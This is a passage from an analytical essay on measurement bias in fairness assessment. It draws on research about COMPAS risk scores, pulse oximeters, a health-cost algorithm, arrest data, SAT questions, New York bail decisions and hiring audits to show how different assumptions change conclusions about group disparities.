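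The pattern is harder to reconcile with WAE if grades are accurate. Suppose both groups have an average ability of 60 and the test lowers group 1's scores by 10 points. A student from group 1 who scores 70 then has an expected ability of 76, compared with 68 in group 0, and should get better grades than the score predicts. Someone who believes in WAE has to argue that the grades are also biased, or that something at college holds these students back. Both are possible, but the scores and grades alone can't show whether either is true.

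### A fair test can have unequal error rates

The main result of Borsboom and colleagues is that yes-or-no decisions based on a test with measurement invariance generally have unequal error rates when groups differ in ability. In their example, everybody is suitable, so the only possible mistake is rejecting someone. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with an ability of 2. But 80% of the lower-scoring group have an ability of 1, compared with 20% of the higher-scoring group, so the test wrongly rejects 13% of the lower-scoring group and 5% of the higher-scoring group.

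A gap in false negative rates doesn't prove that the test measures the groups differently, because the gap can appear even when equally able people face the same risk of being wrongly rejected. In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable people who were accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted people who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was unreliable.

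*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects a reversed inequality in the part of this work where one group's abilities are more spread out than the other's. It also shows that the conflict doesn't require bell-shaped distributions, only that the chance of acceptance rises with ability and that the groups' distributions belong to the same broad family of shapes. Heesen and Romeijn point out that this result is stronger than those of Kleinberg and Chouldechova. A test with measurement invariance will usually have neither equal error rates nor equally reliable predictions, while the earlier results still allow a tool to have one of the two.

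Both papers assume that ability is known to differ between groups. An auditor who sees unequal error rates can't infer that ability differs, because a biased test given to groups of equal ability can also produce them.

### The need for one unbiased measure

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested both kinds of invariance on data from 176 American colleges. They estimated students' underlying ability from high school grades and three parts of the SAT, then checked whether students with the same estimated ability got the same scores. For the mathematics test, they rejected the hypothesis of equal scores in about 75% of the comparisons between Black and White students and 30% of those between Hispanic and White students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than White students with the same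 underlying ability. Almost a quarter of the significant differences in predicted college grades lost significance once the analysis allowed for imprecise scores, which fits the explanation from luck.

This way of detecting bias relies on an assumption as well as the recorded data. Culpepper and colleagues state that studies of measurement invariance assume at least one of the measures is unbiased.

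In a hypothetical case, two groups are equally able, but three tests each lower group 1's scores by 5 points and a fourth lowers them by 8. A researcher who treats one of the first three as unbiased finds a 5-point gap in ability and a 3-point bias in the fourth test. A researcher who treats the fourth as unbiased finds an 8-point gap in ability and concludes that the other three favour group 1. The data show that the gap between the groups is 3 points larger on the fourth test, but they are consistent with any amount of bias shared by all four tests.

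### What assumptions buy

An assumption doesn't have to be as strong as WYSIWYG or WAE to be useful. In the example with recorded offence rates of 30% and 20%, weaker assumptions give *bounds*, the smallest and largest values that fit the data:

| Assumption | True rate in group 0 | True rate in group 1 | True gap (group 0 minus group 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police never list a non-offender | 30% to 100% | 20% to 100% | −70 to +80 points |
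| They also record at least half the offenders in each group | 30% to 60% | 20% to 40% | −10 to +40 points |
| They also record at least 80% of them | 30% to 37.5% | 20% to 25% | +5 to +17.5 points |
| The records are complete | 30% | 20% | +10 points |

If the police record more than two-thirds of offenders in each group, then group 0 offends more, even if the records are incomplete. Knowing which way the police are biased is less helpful. Suppose they record at least half of the offenders in each group, and at least as large a share in group 0 as in group 1. Group 0's offending rate could then be anywhere from 10 points below group 1's to 20 points above it. This rules out the largest gaps but doesn't establish which group offends more.

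*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how wrong the records would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) developed a version for tools that predict reoffending. It starts from the number of hidden reoffenders, people who committed another offence but were not arrested for it.

Suppose a group has 100 defendants. The police rearrest 40, of whom the tool had rated 20 high-risk. It had also rated 15 of the other 60 high-risk. Now suppose 10 of those 60 are hidden reoffenders. The true error rates depend on how the tool rated these 10:

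| | Judged by arrests | All 10 rated low-risk | All 10 rated high-risk | 5 rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| High-risk ratings that are right | 57% | 57% | 86% | 71% |

The second and third columns of figures are the bounds. If F is the number of people without a rearrest whom the tool rated high-risk, N the number of people without a rearrest, and h the number of hidden reoffenders (no larger than F), then

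(F − h)/(N − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ F/(N − h)

Fogliato and colleagues prove similar bounds for the other two rows. The last column adds the assumption that a reoffender's chance of arrest doesn't depend on anything the tool uses. In that case, the tool should have rated hidden reoffenders like the recorded ones, half of them high-risk, and each range shrinks to a single value. But the assumption is doubtful for a tool that uses past arrests, since people who escape arrest now may have escaped it before and so have low scores.

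### How little hidden reoffending changes the verdict on COMPAS

Many people attributed COMPAS's lower false positive rate and higher false negative rate for white defendants to the difference in recorded reoffending. That explanation suggests the gaps might close if the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by supposing that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded, which makes the groups' reoffending rates equal. They assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records for black defendants were complete. They call both assumptions implausible but say they simplify the mathematics, and their results extend to cases where the records also miss black reoffenders.

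For most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low ratings, the true gaps were larger than the recorded ones, and no division made both error rates equal between the groups. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them high-risk. Both can't be true, however many hidden reoffenders there are, so under these assumptions unrecorded offences by white defendants can't explain away both of ProPublica's findings.

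Hidden reoffenders, who reoffend without being arrested, also weaken Northpointe's defence. COMPAS scores are about equally well calibrated for both races when reoffending is measured by arrests. But if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the scores might fail a standard test of calibration. At about 7%, they would fail it whatever scores the hidden reoffenders had. On a different test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough for a failure if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues ruled out such extreme concentrations, the number rose only to 30.

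They then examined a tool they had built from Pennsylvania sentencing records. This tool had the opposite problem, overestimating the risk of white offenders when judged by arrests. The obvious correction would lower white offenders' scores and widen the racial gap. But the miscalibration could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, again assuming complete records for black offenders. In that case, a court that made the correction could be introducing a bias.

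Some results are less informative. When reoffending is measured by arrests, COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender 69% of the time. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

The same approach works for selective labels, where outcomes are missing for defendants a court never released. Fogliato and colleagues mention that Kallus and Zhou derived similar conditions for this case in 2018. In both cases, the analysis shows how much hidden reoffending it would take to change a conclusion about fairness, but not how much there is. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that surveys of self-reported offences and studies of wrongful arrests and convictions could justify narrower assumptions.

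## Evidence from checking one measurement against another

A court or hospital that wants to know how far its records are wrong can sometimes measure the same people or events in another way. How much this settles depends on how close the second measurement comes to the construct. Researchers have run such checks on four kinds of records, here ordered from the closest comparison to the most distant:

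| Recorded data | Second measurement | Relation to the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter reading | Oxygen in a sample of arterial blood | Almost the construct itself |
| Cost of care | Chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness | A better proxy |
| Arrests | Crimes that victims report | Covers only part of it |
| Answers to one SAT question | Score on the whole section | Comes from the same test |

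### Pulse oximeters and arterial blood

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates *oxygen saturation*, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. It shines two wavelengths of light through the tissue, and how much of each the blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries. A laboratory machine called a co-oximeter measures saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery. Because drawing this blood is invasive, staff rely on the clip between samples.

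In 2020, researchers compared the two measurements in American hospital records, using pairs taken within ten minutes of each other. They counted how often the blood sample was below 88% when the device showed 92% to 96%. Doctors call this *occult hypoxaemia*, low oxygen that the device has missed.

| Hospital records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 samples (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 samples (3.6%) |
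| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 samples (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 samples (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and cardiovascular condition hardly changed them.

These percentages measure how often a given reading was wrong, so they depend on base rates, as predictive parity does. Suppose a device shows 92% to 96% for 20% of patients with low oxygen and 50% of all other patients, whatever their race. If 5% of one group and 15% of the other have low oxygen, about 2% of these readings will be wrong in the first group and 7% in the second. The percentages can therefore differ threefold even when the device works the same way for both groups.

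A better check is to start from the blood sample and compare readings for patients with the same true saturation. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, did this for five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service (NHS) had sent to covid patients at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with darker skin, and collected 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records the light reflected by the skin, whereas earlier studies had mostly used race or ethnicity as a proxy for skin colour.

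At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Even a difference this small can matter, because the NHS told patients at home to seek medical help when their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. For every model, the rate was at least twice as high on dark skin.

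A small shift can have this effect because many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and a device's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The device will show more than 94% about 16% of the time if it reads 1 point too high on average, and about 31% of the time if it reads 2 points too high.

False alarms were less common on darker skin, as one would expect if the readings were simply shifted upwards. A lower cut-off for light skin or a higher one for dark skin would then correct much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it, because changing the cut-off cannot make the readings more precise. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans on general wards, found that readings for Black patients were less precise as well as more biased.

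Some later studies found a smaller racial difference than the 2020 study did. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of measurements for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients that found rates of 6.2% and 3.6%. In both studies, the rate for Black patients was less than twice the rate for White patients, although the studies covered different kinds of patients. Skin colour may not explain all of the difference. In two American intensive care databases, commonly measured clinical differences between patients accounted for 9% of the effect of race in one and 44% in the other.

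The evidence on what happens to patients afterwards is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial disparities in the clinical effects of missed low oxygen. The experiment by Martin and colleagues is also limited because all its patients were on ventilators in intensive care, whereas the NHS had supplied the devices for use at home.

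Oxygen saturation readings from these devices are off by up to about 1.5 points on average, so WYSIWYG is false for them. This doesn't support WAE, because the blood test measures each patient and nobody has to assume anything about groups. The direction of the error also makes WAE risky. If two groups have the same average reading but the device overstates one group's saturation by a point, that group's true saturation is lower. A hospital that took the equal readings as evidence of equality would miss the gap.

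Regulators have been slow to act on these findings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency wants manufacturers to test devices across the range of skin pigmentation, and to state prominently on the label if a device performs comparably across that range. The FDA expects some devices already on sale to meet the new criteria without major changes. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the coming year.

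Manufacturers have begun to publish comparisons by skin tone. In July, Philips (2026) announced its own finding that the accuracy of a new sensor varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups. However, average accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare. Martin and colleagues found that neither average bias nor the standard industry measure of accuracy adequately reflected how much more often the devices missed low oxygen in people with dark skin.

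### Health costs and illness

A hospital can't directly measure how much a patient needs extra care, but it has better evidence of that need than its bills. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for programmes for people with complex needs. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, this one product covers 70 million patients a year.

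The algorithm predicts each patient's future health costs, and does so accurately according to the slides. If the construct is cost, WYSIWYG is true. Obermeyer and colleagues then used a second set of measurements, active chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness, to compare Black and White patients with the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker at any given score.

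The cause is lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, as in the hospital programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues analysed. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $800 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $4,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. If the programme admits everyone above $4,000, a Black patient has to be sicker to get in, even though the algorithm predicts both patients' costs correctly.

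*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By that estimate, using cost to measure illness had reduced the number of Black patients in a programme of fixed size by 62%. The effect is this large partly because such programmes take only the patients with the highest scores, and a modest error in measuring illness can greatly change who is at the very top.

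The standard behind this estimate is that patients with the same score should have the same needs. It doesn't require Black and White patients to be equally ill on average, and they probably weren't in the programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues analysed. If Black patients need help more often, enrolling the same percentage of each group, as WAE recommends, would include too few Black patients.

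This case therefore counts against both worldviews when they are applied to illness. It supports replacing the label, because a hospital can train the same kind of model to predict chronic conditions without first deciding how large the gap between the groups should be.

The number of chronic conditions is a better proxy than cost because it shows how ill someone is, but illness may not be the right construct, since a care programme may be meant for the patients it can help most. A patient with seven conditions might already have all the care that could make a difference, while a patient with three might avoid a hospital stay if a nurse called every week. If so, ranking patients by illness would correct the racial bias in cost but still select some of the wrong people.

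### Arrests and the crimes that victims report

For crime, the second measurement is incomplete. Many researchers regard arrests for violence as less distorted than other arrests, because the police have less discretion about whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) between 2007 and 2016. (Fogliato also led the sensitivity analysis of COMPAS.)

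Each record describes the offender, including their race, whether or not the police arrested anyone. Fogliato and colleagues kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how many ended in an arrest:

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate for White offenders | Arrest rate for Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
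| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

The gaps are in the opposite direction from the one many fairness papers assume. If these were the only errors in the records, arrests would understate violence by Black offenders more than violence by White offenders.

In Tennessee, police arrested White offenders for simple assault 20 percentage points more often than Black offenders. Much of this gap comes from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders were Black, and only 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest. Within each of these two places, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Across 14 of the state's main cities, the gap within a city averaged only 4 points.

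Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police departments may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. If the first explanation is right, the people most harmed by the low arrest rates are mostly Black, because at least four-fifths of the assaults by Black offenders in these data had Black victims.

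The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for the victim's age, the weapon, the place and other circumstances. The remaining differences were close to zero for assault and larger for robbery. But the estimates changed when they reweighted the incidents. For simple assaults on Black victims, the difference reversed, and White offenders seemed less likely to be arrested. The researchers conclude that their model can't establish a causal effect of race, and that earlier studies with similar models may have the same problem.

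#### What the police never hear about

These data include only crimes that the police know about. According to the National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews a sample of American households, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. For the four types of violent crime that both the survey and arrest statistics cover, the racial mix of offenders described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested. This seems to conflict with the table, in which White offenders are arrested more often.

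Differences in reporting could reconcile the two. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes with Black victims are generally more likely to be reported to the police. Suppose victims report 36% of simple assaults by White offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders. If police make arrests in 57% of the reported assaults by White offenders and 43% of those by Black offenders, as in the table, then about 21% of all assaults lead to arrest in both groups. I invented these reporting rates to illustrate how two biases can cancel.

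For violent crime, WYSIWYG is badly wrong when comparing places, since an assault in Nashville was twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one in Memphis, but arrests may be a roughly accurate measure of the average racial gap in offending. The victim survey is evidence against assuming WAE and attributing the recorded racial gap in violent arrests to police bias, although it doesn't show what caused the gap in offending.

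Drug offences, by contrast, seldom have a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend more on where officers look. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, but they don't estimate the difference. The natural second measurement is to ask people what they have done. Most such self-reports come from young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County in Arizona, and the results may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

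A court that corrected all its rearrest data in one direction could thus be right about drug offences and wrong about robbery. The sensitivity analysis of COMPAS, for example, assumed that the hidden reoffenders were White, which may be reasonable for drug offences. But for robberies known to the police, the table suggests that a larger share of Black offenders than of White offenders escaped arrest.

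Knowing the true arrest rate for each offence would not be enough to correct a risk tool, because the tool's label describes a person over a period of time. Suppose the police arrest people for 54% of assaults in one city and 26% in another, and each assault has the same independent chance of an arrest within a city. Someone who commits one assault is about twice as likely to be recorded as a reoffender in the first city. Someone who commits three has a 90% chance of being recorded in the first city and a 59% chance in the second. The size of the error depends on how often people offend, which the FBI data don't show because they don't identify offenders across incidents.

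The data have other weaknesses. Victims can misdescribe offenders, police arrest some innocent people, and some agencies may not report incidents that led to no arrest. The records also count most Hispanic people as White, which could hide a difference between Hispanic and other White offenders.

### SAT questions and the total score

A testing company often has no measurement outside the test, so it compares each question with the others. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people with the same total score but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. One common index is

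DIF = Σ w(s) × [p₁(s) − p₀(s)]

where p₁(s) and p₀(s) are the shares of groups 1 and 0 with total score s who answer correctly, and w(s) is the share of group 1 with that score. Suppose half of group 1 scores 40 and half scores 60. At 40, the question is answered correctly by 50% of group 1 and 54% of group 0, and at 60 by 80% and 82%. The index is 0.5 × (−0.04) + 0.5 × (−0.02), or −0.03, so group 1 does 3 percentage points worse than its total scores predict.

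In 2003 Roy Freedle, of the Educational Testing Service, argued that the verbal section of the SAT was biased. Black test-takers tended to do slightly worse on easy questions and slightly better on hard ones than White test-takers with the same total score. He proposed reporting an extra score based only on the harder half of the questions. Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, applied his method to newer data and confirmed that verbal questions functioned differently for the two groups. Friedler and colleagues cited this finding in 2016 as an example of measurement bias.

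Dorans (2010) had already objected, in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, that Santelices and Wilson used small samples of Californian students, with about 900 Black test-takers in each 1999 sample. Two of their samples answered the same questions in different orders, but the correlation between DIF and the share of people answering correctly was −0.41 in one and −0.14 in the other. Dorans repeated the analysis with 28,753 Black and 227,931 White test-takers from across the country and found a correlation of −0.18, or −0.29 with a different measure of difficulty. For the 1994 edition, the correlation was −0.02.

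He also found that the differences on individual questions were small. Across the 78 questions of the 1999 edition, the index ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, so Black test-takers lost, on average, less than a tenth of a point on even the question least favourable to them. ETS had been screening questions for DIF since the late 1980s, so large differences would have been surprising.

Dorans traces much of Freedle's result to an error in arithmetic. Freedle divided the number of correct answers by the number of people who attempted a question, leaving out those who skipped it. If 40 of 100 people answer a late question correctly and 50 skip it, their success rate is 40%, but Freedle's method gives 80%. Because groups skip questions at different rates, the method can create differences between them. Dorans and Zeller (2004), in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, had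 already done their own analysis of the old tests and got results inconsistent with Freedle's.

Dorans works for ETS, which has an interest in defending the test, but his criticism doesn't depend on trusting him. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a sample thirty times larger gives a more precise estimate, so the SAT questions are now a weak example of measurement bias.

They are not evidence that the SAT is fair either. White test-takers answered 62% of the 78 questions correctly on average and Black test-takers 49%, a gap of about 10 questions. If something unrelated to verbal ability made every question equally harder for Black test-takers, their total scores would fall, and the comparison would match them with less able White test-takers. Every question would then look fair. Because the total score is made up of the same questions, DIF averages about zero across a whole test, whether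 the 10-question gap comes entirely from verbal ability or entirely from bias.

So the check supports neither WYSIWYG nor WAE for verbal ability, but it does make it unlikely that a few badly chosen questions produced the gap.

### The regress of proxies

A second measurement can be biased too, and checking it requires a third. Sleep clinics often use a pulse oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, compared the oximeter with measurements of airflow. Scoring by the oximeter's oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White participants. A clinic that had used the oximeter as the standard for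 validating a sleep questionnaire would have carried this error into the validation.

As with the four tests that shared a bias, comparing the gap between groups on two measurements reveals only the difference between their biases:

gap in first − gap in second = bias in first − bias in second

An imperfect second measurement can still be useful. If the two gaps differ by 10 points and the second measurement's bias is at most 3 points in either direction, the first measurement's bias is between 7 and 13 points.

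Defending a second measurement therefore means arguing about how large its own bias could be, and in which direction. The co-oximeter analyses arterial blood outside the body, so the colour of the patient's skin has no obvious way to affect the result. Someone could still object that saturation is only a proxy for how much oxygen reaches the organs, but that would question the choice of construct without showing that the clip measures saturation accurately.

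Records of chronic conditions are easier to doubt, because a patient usually has to see a doctor before a condition is recorded. If Black patients have worse access to care, the records probably miss more of their illnesses. This error is in the same direction as the error in costs, so the comparison probably understates how biased costs are. The conclusion that costs understate Black patients' needs still holds, but the 46.5% figure is less certain and may be too low.

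With arrests, doubts about the second measurement, the victim survey, can reverse the conclusion. The survey is a useful check on the police because it doesn't depend on them, but it does depend on what victims noticed and were willing to tell an interviewer. If victims and police officers share a tendency to suspect Black men, the survey and the arrest data could agree and both be wrong.

Checking the SAT requires a measurement from outside the test, usually college grades. SAT scores overpredict college grades for Black students, a pattern that imprecise scores alone can produce. Dorans reports that high school grades overpredict by even more, so a college that dropped the SAT and relied on high school grades alone would make larger errors of this kind. The people who grade college work may also be biased. A researcher could test this by giving them identical essays under different names.

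## Evidence from experiments and natural experiments

Researchers can test whether names affect grades by giving graders identical essays under different names. They don't need a true measure of the essays' quality, because the essays are the same and any difference in average grades must come from the names. Researchers can't send fictitious defendants through bail hearings, but courts sometimes create a natural experiment by assigning judges to cases by rota. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants on average, so differences in their release rates come from the judges.

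### A judge who releases everyone

Shortly after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, asked whether judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate when the defendants would behave the same way if released. They define *misconduct* as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Answering the question is difficult because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

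Their solution starts from an imaginary judge who releases everyone. If the rota assigns her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is the rate for all defendants. No real judge releases everyone, but some release more defendants than others. Suppose three judges release 60%, 70% and 80% of a group's defendants, and 20%, 24% and 28% of those they release commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 36% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group is 36%.

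This average is enough to compare equally risky defendants, even though nobody knows which of the detained ones were risky. In a made-up court, one judge sees 1,000 defendants from each group, and the extrapolation has put the groups' average risk at 30% and 40%:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would commit misconduct if released | 300 | 400 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 180 | 200 |
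| Released, and did not | 630 | 510 |
| Release rate for all defendants | 81% | 71% |
| Release rate for those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 50% |
| Release rate for those who would not | 90% | 85% |

The overall gap is 10 points, but it is 10 points among risky defendants and 5 points among safe ones. Arnold and colleagues average these two gaps, using the overall risk of 35% as the weight:

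0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5 = 6.75

The difference in risk accounts for 3.25 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 6.75 points remain between people who would behave the same way.

The New York data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap that falls to 6.8 points after allowing for the courtroom and time of the hearing. Arnold and colleagues extrapolated with three different curves:

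| Curve | Estimated risk, white defendants | Estimated risk, Black defendants | Gap between equally risky defendants | Share of the 6.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Local (relies most on the most lenient judges) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

They prefer the most cautious result, 62%, and attribute that share to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. They also estimate that 87% of the judges released Black defendants less often than equally risky white ones.

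Disparate impact in this sense doesn't require prejudice. A judge who applied the same cut-off to accurate forecasts could still produce such a gap, because the forecasts would be higher on average for the group with more misconduct. Corbett-Davies and Goel would consider that judge fair, while Arnold and colleagues count the gap as *statistical discrimination*, one form of disparate impact. With further modelling, Arnold and colleagues find evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias in New York.

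Yeom and Tschantz's criterion leads to a different result. With the local curve, the 6.8-point gap in release rates is smaller than the 9-point gap in risk, so there is no disparity amplification. With the straight line, the gap in risk is 6.2 points, so there is slight amplification.

### What the New York estimate assumes

The finding of a gap does not depend much on the choice of curve. When a judge releases 90% of defendants, only the behaviour of the remaining 10% is unknown. Whatever those defendants would have done, the gap between equally risky white and Black defendants is between 4 and 7 points. At a release rate of 80%, it is between 2 and 9 points. If white defendants' risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear, which is well above any of the three estimates.

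The method requires data on several judges who each handle several cases from the group in question, which makes it hard to apply to small groups or small courts (*Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System*, 2022).

Arnold and colleagues also assume that the rota makes the judges' cases comparable and that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. They could partly check the first assumption, and found that lenient and strict judges saw defendants with similar recorded characteristics, although the evidence was weaker for Black defendants than for white ones.

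The most important assumption here is that the misconduct records are accurate. If the police are more likely to rearrest a Black defendant for the same new crime, the estimates overstate Black defendants' risk and understate the disparate impact. If the two groups' true risk were equal, as WAE assumes, all of the 6.8 points would be disparate impact, compared with 62% to 79% under WYSIWYG, which takes the records as accurate.

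Arnold and colleagues suggest for this reason that their estimate may be a lower bound, but whether it is depends on the direction of the error. In the violent incidents that Fogliato and colleagues studied, police arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders, and errors of that kind would make the estimate too high.

A better check counts only missed court dates, not rearrests, because missed dates don't depend on whom the police choose to arrest. The results were similar. This measure also fits the law more closely, because New York judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will not appear.

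The extrapolation counts against WAE for recorded misconduct, since Black defendants' estimated risk is 6 to 9 points higher on all three curves. It also counts against WYSIWYG for the judges' decisions. A developer who used past detention as a label for dangerousness would train a model on a record that differs between equally risky people.

### Identical applications with different names

In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count how many get a call back. The applicants are otherwise comparable, but their names suggest different races or sexes. One large American audit, by Kline, Rose and Walters, found a 6-percentage-point gap in callback rates between distinctively white and Black names at car-industry firms. Because the researchers assign the names at random, the gap can't come from the applicants' experience or education, although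 a name may also suggest social class.

Such a gap is evidence against WYSIWYG for callbacks, so a company should not train a hiring model on past callbacks as if they recorded merit. But the audit doesn't test whether résumés reflect merit equally well in both groups. If the made-up college's test takes 0.2 off every score in group 1, an admissions office that treats everyone with a score of 0.5 alike will pass an audit, even though the group 1 applicants with that score have an ability of 0.7. If the office corrects for this by adding 0.2 to group 1's scores, it will treat equally able people alike but fail the audit.

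An experiment on one decision does not show whether other people discriminated in earlier decisions. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone after reading a police report. Randomly describing the suspect as Black or white in the report would reveal discrimination in charging, but not whether the police had discriminated in deciding whom to arrest.

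An audit can't test WAE either. The researchers made the applicants equal, so the result would be the same whether or not real applicants from the two groups differ on average.

### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, extend the audit to the step from construct to record. They begin with an imaginary clinic in which a nurse writes up each patient's history and a doctor then decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists study the doctor's recommendations and reach different conclusions:

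| What the economist holds equal | Whom the doctor recommends for screening more often |
|---|---|
| The nurse's file and what the patient tells the doctor | Black patients, by a little |
| What the patient tells the nurse and the doctor | White patients, by a little |
| Whether the patient has cancer | White patients, by a lot |

All three results can be correct. The nurses use more serious language about white patients, and the doctor only partly corrects for it. Black patients are also less likely to know their family's medical history, so their files are less informative even before the nurse adds notes.

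The quality that the researcher holds equal is the *reference qualification*. *Direct discrimination* is unequal treatment of people with the same record. *Systemic discrimination* is the part of the gap that arises because discrimination in earlier decisions gave equally qualified people different records. Together they make up *total discrimination*:

total = direct + systemic

#### Work experience

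To measure both parts, Bohren and colleagues sent about 1,000 applications to car-industry firms. Some of the fictitious applicants had no experience and others had one previous job in the same sector. They also asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it, and differed little by race.

| | White names | Black names |
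|---|---|---|
| Callbacks without experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| Callbacks with experience | 31% | 27% |

An audit of experienced applicants alone would find a gap of only 4 points. It would miss the 12.4-point gap among beginners, who still have to get that experience.

A simplified calculation shows how the two rounds interact. Suppose each beginner applies for eight jobs, the median number of openings in the areas studied, and the applications succeed or fail independently. Each application gives a white beginner a 14.1% chance of an offer (0.256 × 0.55) and a Black beginner a 7.3% chance. After eight applications, about 70% of the white beginners and 45% of the Black beginners have found a job.

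Both groups then apply again, some with experience and some without. On average, 19.7% of applications from white candidates lead to an offer, compared with 12.7% of those from Black candidates, a gap of 7 points. If Black candidates had experience as often as white candidates but employers treated them as before, their rate would be 15.6%. About 3 points of the gap are therefore systemic and 4 are direct.

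The split depends partly on the order of the calculation, which Bohren and colleagues acknowledge can matter. The systemic part is only 2 points if the calculation starts by giving white candidates as little experience as Black candidates. When they also account for the number of jobs in each area, Bohren and colleagues estimate that systemic discrimination makes up nearly half of the total at the median. Systemic discrimination matters less where there are very few jobs, because hardly anyone gains experience, and where there are very many, because nearly everyone does.

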